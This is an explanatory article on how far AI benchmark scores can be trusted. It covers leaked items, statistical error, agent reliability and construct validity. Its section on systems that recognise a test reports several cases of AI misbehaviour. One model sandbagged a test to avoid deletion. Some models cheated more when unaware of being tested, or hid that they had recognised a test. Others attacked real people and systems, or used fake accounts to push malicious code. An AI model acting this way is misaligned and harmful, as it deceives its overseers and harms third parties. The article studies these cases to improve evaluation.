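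Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, complains that OpenAI published the audit's results but not its verdict on each item. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate a model's score on the sound items alone. Developers have kept quoting scores on the benchmark. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7.

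### Errors in both directions

A hypothetical benchmark of 600 items shows how these faults combine. Suppose a system can solve 60% of sound items it hasn't seen, 100 items have tests that reject every honest solution, and 120 items have leaked, spread evenly over sound and broken ones. The system remembers the official fix for every leaked item, and that fix passes even unfair tests because it contains the details they check for.

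| Condition of the benchmark | Items passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 360 | 60% |
| 100 broken items, no leaks | 300 | 50% |
| No broken items, 120 leaked | 408 | 68% |
| 100 broken items and 120 leaked | 360 | 60% |

If *p* is the share of sound, unseen items that the system can solve, *b* the share of broken items and *c* the share of leaked items, then:

Score = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)*p*

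Broken items lower the score and leaks raise it. In the last row the two errors happen to cancel, so the score is right, and nobody could tell from it that 120 of the 360 passes came from memory. Lax tests would raise the score further.

These faults also distort rankings. Broken items affect all systems in roughly the same way, but the effect of leaks depends on what each developer used for training. Suppose a rival can solve 66% of sound items and has seen none of them. It scores 55% on the faulty benchmark and ranks below the weaker system, which scores 60%. Removing only the broken items wouldn't correct the ranking, because the weaker system would then score 68% and the rival 66%.

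### How evaluators look for contamination

The most direct way to detect leaked questions is to search the training data for the benchmark's text. Ganhotra describes a 2024 study in which Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared two older coding benchmarks with models' training data. The models did better on the items most similar to the training data than on the least similar ones, by between 32% and 62.5%. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because problems that resemble a lot of existing code may be easier.

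Overlap searches also miss paraphrases and translations. A search for the text of the Django item might have missed the release notes that mention "edit_only", although they revealed the crucial detail. And leading developers rarely let outsiders search their training data.

OpenAI's memory probe avoids that obstacle, because anyone who can converse with a model can try it. A successful recitation is strong evidence of a leak, but a failed one is little evidence against one, since a model may have learned something useful from an item it can't recite.

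Evaluators can also use items that did not exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, records when each problem appeared, so an evaluator can count only those that appeared after the model's training cutoff. The training data can't contain copies of these problems, provided that the developer gives an accurate cutoff date and hasn't updated the model since, but it may contain older problems that closely resemble them. Evaluators also have to keep finding new items, because today's will be in the training data of next year's models. They can't use this method with SWE-bench Verified, because its items all predate the release of SWE-bench in 2023.

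The last common method compares scores on familiar and unfamiliar items. Scale AI keeps part of SWE-Bench Pro private, including tasks from commercial code that was never public. Its paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, reports that scores fall on the commercial code and concludes that models are less capable on problems new to them. But the commercial tasks may also be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before the public items appeared can help separate the two explanations. If its score falls just as much, difficulty is the more likely cause. The comparison can also miss a leak if the unfamiliar items are easier, because this hides the advantage that memory gives on the familiar ones.

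None of these methods would catch a system that copies the fix from a project's history during the test. Someone has to read the record of what the system did to find that.

### Systems that recognise a test

GPT-5.2's reasoning on the Django item also included the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The model had not seen any tests, but it wrote its patch expecting a grader to run some.

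When a system recognises a test, this does limited damage to a claim about its coding ability. A patch that really works shows that the system can write such a patch, whether or not it thought it was being tested. The main exception is a system that fails on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

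A system's ability to recognise a test weakens the evidence more when the claim concerns what the system *will* do, such as whether it obeys a restriction when nobody is checking. Evaluators can't observe every future use, so they infer behaviour elsewhere from behaviour in tests, assuming that the two are much the same. They may not be if the system can recognise a test, and repeating that test won't reveal the difference. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of deceiving people might appear harmless in an evaluation and act differently after release.

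Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers reduced a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they raised it. In November 2026 peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran a task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

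Both results suggest that tests make models look better than they are, but Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the reverse. All six models they compared did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in similar situations from real use, where an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate a lot, in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the other when it was wrong.

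These findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added not only mentioned a test but also said that it measured agent behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. If results depend on a model's guess about the purpose, the model may do better than it would in real use when it guesses right and worse when it guesses wrong. Test recognition could then bias a result in either direction, as faulty grading and leaks do.

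### What voiced suspicion does not prove

Recent models raise the possibility of a test very often. In results that UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented on 2 December, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (The AI Security Institute, or AISI, is a British government body, and an alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

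At that rate, 1,000 test runs would include only 40 in which the model did not raise the possibility. If it misbehaved in 5% of such runs, there would still be a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of seeing no misbehaviour in those 40. A large and reassuring set of results could therefore contain little evidence about how the model acts when it does not suspect a test.

Anthropic has published a slightly different figure, based on signs inside the model rather than on what it wrote. In 43% of its audit transcripts, those signs indicated that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that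 information, readers know they should trust the audit less but not which way to adjust its conclusions.

A model may write that it suspects a test and still act exactly as it would have otherwise. Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests this, since merely announcing a test changed little.

A model can also recognise a test without saying so. IAPS cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed any awareness of them in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. An evaluator who counted only the open remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

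The suspicion can also be wrong, and believing that nothing is real can make a system dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

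A model's stated suspicion that it is being tested also may not explain what it did. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

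Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in assessments of this incident, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have recognised the test. More tests that the models can recognise would not show which explanation is right, because good results would be expected either way. Records of comparable real use could help, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference between its safety tests and real use directly.

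## How exact a score is

A benchmark score would not be exact even if the grading were sound, no items had leaked and the system couldn't recognise the test. The score depends partly on which items the test contains, so the system would probably score a little higher or lower on another set of equally good items (sampling error). It may also answer differently when given the same items again (run-to-run variation).

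### Sampling error and run-to-run variation

Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 items correctly, and the 200 are a random sample from a large pool. The standard error estimates how far such a score typically lies from the score the model would get on the whole pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items marked right or wrong, where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of items:

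Standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) = 0.028

The standard error is about 2.8 percentage points. A range extending 1.96 standard errors (here about 5.5 points) on either side of the score includes the pool score for roughly 95% of samples. The model's 95% interval therefore runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

If the model answers each item once, this formula covers both kinds of error together. Scores vary from run to run partly because language models usually generate text with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Even at a temperature of 0, which should make every run identical, small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic still change some words.

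*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model, supporting software and temperature, running each ten times on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not help. A 2-point gain reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

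Repeating a test cannot measure its sampling error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that never change their answers and get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. The gap stays at 2 however often an evaluator reruns the test. But a different 100 questions would typically change either score by about 5, so the gap is very weak evidence about which model is better.

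The total variance is the sum of the variances (squared standard errors) from the two kinds of error. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, and its runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points for a single run. Run-to-run variation therefore makes up about a quarter of the variance (1.1² ÷ 2.15²), and the choice of items makes up the rest. Averaging more runs would reduce the standard error, but not below about 1.9 points.

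### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model scores 84%, also on 200 items. If the two models were tested on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap is √(2.8² + 2.6²), or about 3.8 points, so the 4-point gap is about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

If both models took the same 200 items, an evaluator can compare them item by item:

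| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 158 | 2 |
| First model wrong | 10 | 30 |

The models had the same result on 188 items, so the whole gap comes from the other 12, of which the second model won ten. Scoring each item +1, −1 or 0 according to which model did better gives this standard error for the gap:

√((12/200 − 0.04²) ÷ 200) = 0.017

The gap is now about 2.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Neither model's score has changed, but the evidence that the second is better has become fairly strong.

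Pairing helps because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores and leaves the gap between them about the same. With separate sets, one model may get easier items. The benefit depends on the same items being hard for both models. If the second model had solved 34 items that the first missed, and the first had solved 26 that the second missed, the scores would still be 80% and 84%, but the standard error would be 3.9 points, no smaller than with separate sets.

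Most real comparisons are less precise than this example. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per item, the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, that would be 2.8 points, so a 4-point gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

Pairing works better when the evaluator also averages several runs. Pairing cancels much of the error from the choice of items, so most of what remains is usually run-to-run variation, which averaging reduces. For a model that scores 50% on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang reports that a gap typically has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant with neither method, about 8 with one, and 2 to 4 with both.

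Evaluators can also work out beforehand whether a test is large enough. Miller calculates that detecting a true 3-point gap four times out of five takes about 969 items, even if scores don't vary between runs. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used subset of GPQA, has 198 questions. In Miller's example of a test that size, one run per model can reliably detect only gaps of 13.2 points or more, and ten runs per model lower this to 7.5. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about nine runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified and 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These run counts account only for run-to-run variation, so they apply to claims about the benchmark's 500 items, not to coding in general.

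### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

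Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy often have nearly the same best estimate, but their intervals differ. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is run-to-run variation, and enough runs can shrink the interval almost to nothing. The interval for generalised accuracy also has to allow for the choice of questions. The 5.5 points in the first example are right for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

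According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guide, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model did better on GPQA-Diamond, but would lack good evidence that it is better at questions of that kind.

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It analyses every system's answers to every question together. In the simplest version, each system has one number for ability and each question has one for difficulty, and the chance *p* of a right answer depends on the difference:

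log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

This formula comes from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing. A system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, 50% at difficulty 1.5, and 18% at difficulty 3. The method assigns a high difficulty to questions that nearly every system misses, and a higher ability to a system that does better than the others on the same questions. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, which lets it estimate how a system would do on new questions drawn from that distribution.

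Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, a set of exam questions in many languages. On GPQA-Diamond, it gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. The simple formula above, for instance, assumes that each system has only one ability, so it can't describe a system that is strong in chemistry and weak in physics. The method includes some ways to check whether its assumptions fit the data.

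Unlike an average, it also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, and that the question writers' difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels were poor.

In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which has questions about whether arguments are valid. The models tended to get a given table question either right every time or wrong every time, but they were more likely to change their answer to the same fallacies question. Extra runs would therefore make the fallacies score more exact, but making the tables score more exact would mainly take more questions.

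### When the items are not a random sample

All estimates of generalised accuracy assume that the items are a random sample from some population. In the document-review lawsuit, the lawyers could draw 2,399 documents at random from those the software had rejected. But nobody has a list of all graduate-level science questions to draw from, and GPQA contains the ones its writers happened to think of. Miller describes the population as hypothetical and unseen.

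In such cases, the standard error indicates at best how much the score might change if the same people wrote another set of questions in the same way. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a tool that generates test conversations for auditing AI systems, states that its intervals apply only to the kind of conversation that the audit's design produces. Generating more conversations narrows the intervals but does not make them apply to what real users type. For a claim about real use, the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty, since it leaves out any difference between the test and real use.

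An evaluator can sometimes avoid the problem by drawing test items at random from a defined population. A company choosing a coding assistant could list every bug its programmers fixed last year and test the assistant on a random 300 of them. The interval would then apply to the assistant's performance on all of last year's bugs, which is close to what the company wants to know.

The usual formula also assumes that items are independent. Many are not, which can make a score look far more exact than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller corrected for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled for a mathematics test that repeats the same 250 questions in ten languages.

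Occasionally we care only about performance on the test items themselves, so there is no sampling error. Wang's examples are a driving theory test with published questions and an important unsolved problem in mathematics. A system's proof of one famous conjecture would matter even if it proved no others.

### Solving a task every time

Run-to-run variation matters for another reason when the system is an agent, which carries out a task in many steps, such as changing a customer's booking. The customer gets one attempt, and an average over many attempts does little to predict whether that one will work.

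*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

An agent can average 80% over 100 tasks without having an 80% chance of solving each one. It might solve the same 80 tasks every time and never solve the other 20, in which case its five-run figure is also 80%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that consistent failures like these allow targeted remedies. A company could give those 20 tasks to its staff, which it couldn't do if the failures fell on different tasks each time.

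Real agents fall between these extremes. Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%, solved 49.1% of tasks five times in a row. That figure would have been about 10% if it had had a 63.5% chance of solving every task. *AgentLens* (2026) shows that a stable average can hide variation in individual results. Across five identical runs of one coding agent, the overall quality score had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of 32 test situations, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

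Agents' results are especially prone to vary between runs because each step affects the next. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature 0 in which a model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). In one run, the model then planned to search for a particular piece of code, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it planned to check the source code more widely, and it succeeded.

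The broadest study of the problem comes from Princeton. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 tasks from τ-bench. They use "reliability" more broadly than psychologists do, to cover four things:

- consistency, or whether repeated runs turn out alike
- robustness to rephrased instructions and technical faults
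- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results

The score for consistency of outcomes on each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the 15 agents' averages range from 0.55 to 0.87. The preprint had reported lower figures because an error in its formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

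Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled technical faults well, but many did worse when only the wording of the instructions changed.

Some of this slow progress may come from how the scores work. The least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it failed so consistently. An agent that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time becomes less consistent as it improves. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and even the least accurate agent scored 0.92 for it, so there was little room for improvement. The study also used only two benchmarks, with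 a single software setup for each.

In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give further reasons why they might be wrong. Unpredictable failures may matter little once accuracy is high enough, although they think unsupervised, high-stakes work would need 99.9% to 99.999%. Reliability could also be improving fast, even if accuracy is improving faster. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each further tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

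Newer models still show a large gap. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
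| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 on tasks solved every time. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so for most of them it could find a solution but not repeat it reliably. Many failed attempts also ended normally, with no error message, after the agent had made valid changes to the records.

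## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it names

More runs and more items make a score more exact, but they don't show that a reasoning benchmark measures reasoning.

### Too narrow, or rewarding something else

A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure. This is called construct underrepresentation, and it is one of the two ways Messick named in which a test can miss its construct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook on measuring AI, gives the example of coding benchmarks that test only function completion and so leave out debugging and code review.

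The gap between what a benchmark measures and the ability it names isn't always obvious from its questions. AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that success on these problems would not predict success on problems with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

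A test may also reward something other than the ability it names (construct-irrelevant variance). In one task from bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises, a model reads, for example, that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Emily is a sheep, and must say what Emily is afraid of. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that the task's 1,000 items fall into three clusters when grouped by which models get them right, and that the clusters match the correct answers. Scores therefore depend partly on which animals a model tends to name, so a model that often answers "wolf" does well on the wolf questions whether or not it has deduced anything.

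Adding items to a benchmark averages out luck on single items, but not a tendency that pushes many answers in the same direction. Evaluators who know about the tendency can sometimes remove its effect, for instance by shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions when a model favours the first one. If they don't know what the tendency is, they can't separate its effect from the ability with a single benchmark.

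Broader coverage helps only up to a point. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Denton and colleagues, was an early statement of the problem. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover from Sesame Street visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark can no more cover general ability than a museum can hold everything, because any finite set of tasks reflects its makers' choices about what to include. Adding more items does not solve this problem, but a developer can respond by claiming a narrower ability.

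### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how carefully researchers deal with these problems when they build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for three of them). Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" and either "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those for relevance and passed 522. Its F1 was 84% on 50 papers that people had also labelled, so it probably discarded some relevant papers. Finally, 29 experts reviewed the 522 and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

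| What the papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition (share of papers with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Took items only from data that happened to be at hand | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Required answers in a structured format, such as computer-readable JSON | 21.1% |
| Compared results with a similar benchmark | 35.2% |
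| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Only about 41% of the papers (0.782 × 0.522) both defined what they set out to measure and used a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often fell short because many target qualities, such as "harmlessness", that people define in different ways. Required answer formats also matter, because a weak model may know the answer but fail to format it correctly.

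The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose only evidence was a remark that the tasks were realistic or a suggestion that the design captured what users want. Far fewer papers made the kind of comparison Cronbach and Meehl had in mind.

Many of these judgements were hard to make. Two reviewers coded each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by choosing options at random and 1 when they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, 0.524 means two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time. That is moderate agreement, so a difference of a few points between two rows of the table means little.

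The sample ends in 2024, and practice may have changed since then. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies and independent testers published elsewhere, and it counts an obscure benchmark as much as a famous one. More importantly, a review of papers can establish only what researchers wrote down. A benchmark may measure its construct well even if its paper offers no evidence, or fail to do so despite a careful definition. Researchers have to look at how models score to find out whether a benchmark measures its construct.

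### Tests that should agree and tests that shouldn't

If a benchmark measures the ability it names, its scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of that ability (convergent evidence) than with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence). In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests may correlate only because they use the same method, so they proposed measuring each of several traits by each of several methods.

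Suppose researchers build two tests of reasoning and two of factual knowledge. In each pair, one test uses multiple-choice questions and the other requires written answers. The table gives invented correlations for two possible outcomes.

| What a pair of tests has in common | If each test measures its ability | If the format dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Format only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
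| Neither | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the last column, the multiple-choice reasoning test correlates more strongly with the multiple-choice knowledge test than with the other reasoning test, so "reasoning" would be a poor name for what it measures. The correlations in the bottom row are above zero because some models are better at nearly everything.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made comparisons of this kind with real scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety. They then grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, according to its paper. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best model from the middling ones, and four on which the ranking depended on whether models followed the answer format. In bAbI, one of the latter four, the instructions asked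 for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items needed two, and 47 of the 53 models failed all 52.

Convergent evidence was good for the capability benchmarks, but discriminant evidence was poor. Reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly to one another, but knowledge benchmarks ranked them in nearly the same way too. Even the convergent evidence was often weak for the safety benchmarks. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs of benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests.

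A word like "bias" may cover several separate things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They compare such a word to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not be correlated. A buyer should still be wary of a model described as "low in bias" based on one such benchmark, since another might well rank it differently.

The method can also confirm a distinction between benchmarks. Over-refusal benchmarks are meant to catch models turning down harmless requests, a fault that refusal benchmarks miss. Models that scored well on one kind tended to score badly on the other, as expected if some models are more cautious than others.

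How well benchmark results agreed depended a good deal on format. Two benchmarks' results for gender bias agreed less than one benchmark's results for gender and race did, when the opposite should hold if both benchmarks measured gender bias. In a regression on reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). That comparison is uncertain because nearly all the refusal benchmarks used an AI model as the judge and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, which left little data for separating the effects of format and subject.

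### A bias test that rewards spotting trick questions

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, is a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. The paper that introduced it, *BBQ* (2021), describes two kinds of question. Some give too little information to answer, so the right choice is an expression of uncertainty such as "not known". Others give enough information to answer.

In one of the incomplete questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype. But Desai and colleagues point out that it may also just be reasoning badly, since the passage doesn't contain the answer.

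An unbiased model could score 0% on 100 such questions if it never detects that information is missing and picks a person at random each time. A model that associates strength with men could score 100% if it has learned to detect incomplete questions and always chooses "not answerable". The second model might still favor men if a company used it to choose warehouse workers.

BBQ also has a bias score, which depends on how often a model's answers follow the stereotype. The model that guesses would score as unbiased, because its guesses favour neither sex. On the incomplete questions, the score couldn't detect the prejudiced model's bias, because that model gives no stereotyped answers. But developers more often report accuracy, and Desai and colleagues found that this is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

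The rankings fit this explanation. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was on average 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Such a gap can arise fairly easily, because the bias benchmarks agree so little among themselves. It shows that BBQ accuracy is unlike the other bias tests, but "bias" may be too loose a label for that to be strong evidence against BBQ. The content of the questions is stronger evidence, because it shows how a model could gain or lose points for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

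A similar problem affects DecodingTrust-Fair, a benchmark in which models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from their race, gender, age and education. It scores models by the gap between their predictions for different groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may produce a larger gap and so get a worse score. Scores on the benchmark correlate negatively with scores on knowledge tests, and this correlation is stronger than the one with bias tests.

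If better reasoning raises BBQ accuracy, newer models will tend to score higher even if their prejudices stay the same. Many may have little room left to improve, though. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ*, a data page with 81 models' results on 999 of the questions, lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for it to separate them.

### A formula for each answer

Correlations between total scores treat each benchmark as a single block. Item response theory works with individual answers, so it can also find odd questions inside a benchmark. The simple formula in the previous section had one number for ability and one for difficulty. A common extension adds a third:

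P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- P(correct) is the chance that a given model answers a given item correctly.
- θ (theta) is the model's ability.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, which equals the ability at which the chance is 50%.
- *a* is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance rises with ability.
- exp is the exponential function.

Take two models with abilities of 0 and 1 and an item of difficulty 0.5. If *a* is 3, their chances of a right answer are 18% and 82%, so the item separates them well. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 44% and 56%, and a single answer gives little information about which model is better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the amount of information an answer provides about ability as *a*²P(1 − P). So when a model has an even chance of success, the item with an *a* of 3 is 36 times as informative as the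 item with an *a* of 0.5. An item with an *a* near zero has little to do with whatever the rest of the test measures, and an evaluator should examine it.

As with the simpler formula, a computer estimates θ, *a* and *b* from many models' answers.

When an item draws on two abilities, each gets its own θ and its own weight:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *d*)))

Here *d* measures how easy the item is. Suppose an item in a bias test has weights of 1.5 on reasoning and 0.3 on fairness, and a *d* of 0. A prejudiced model with strong reasoning (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1) has a 94% chance of getting it right, while a fair model with average reasoning (θ₁ = 0, θ₂ = 2) has a 65% chance. The item measures fairness a little, but it mostly measures reasoning.

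Desai and colleagues checked their correlations using the one-ability version, without the discrimination term. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one ability shared by both, then a separate ability for each, and compared how well the two fits predicted held-back answers. They scored each fit by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate abilities raised this chance by only 0.011 for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for a refusal and an over-refusal benchmark, so those two clearly need separate abilities.

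### Separating safety from reasoning

In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) applied the version with several abilities to 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The researchers didn't specify what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis produced two main factors, which are dimensions inferred statistically from the pattern of answers. Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis from scratch. The table gives the correlation of some benchmark scores with each factor.

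| Benchmark | Intended to measure | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| GPQA | reasoning | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| HarmBench | safety | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak | safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | safety | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | safety | −0.89 | 0.21 |

Ai2 doesn't explain the minus signs in the last column. The direction of a factor is arbitrary, because reversing it together with all its weights leaves every prediction unchanged. The size of the number shows how strong the link is. HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, is strongly linked to the safety factor, and BBQ has no link to it.

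This is better evidence about BBQ than the comparison with other bias tests, because it doesn't depend on those tests agreeing with one another. It is partly circular, because each benchmark's answers helped define the factors that Ai2 then compared it with. The safety factor also comes mostly from tests of harmful requests, so BBQ could still measure a kind of fairness that this factor doesn't include.

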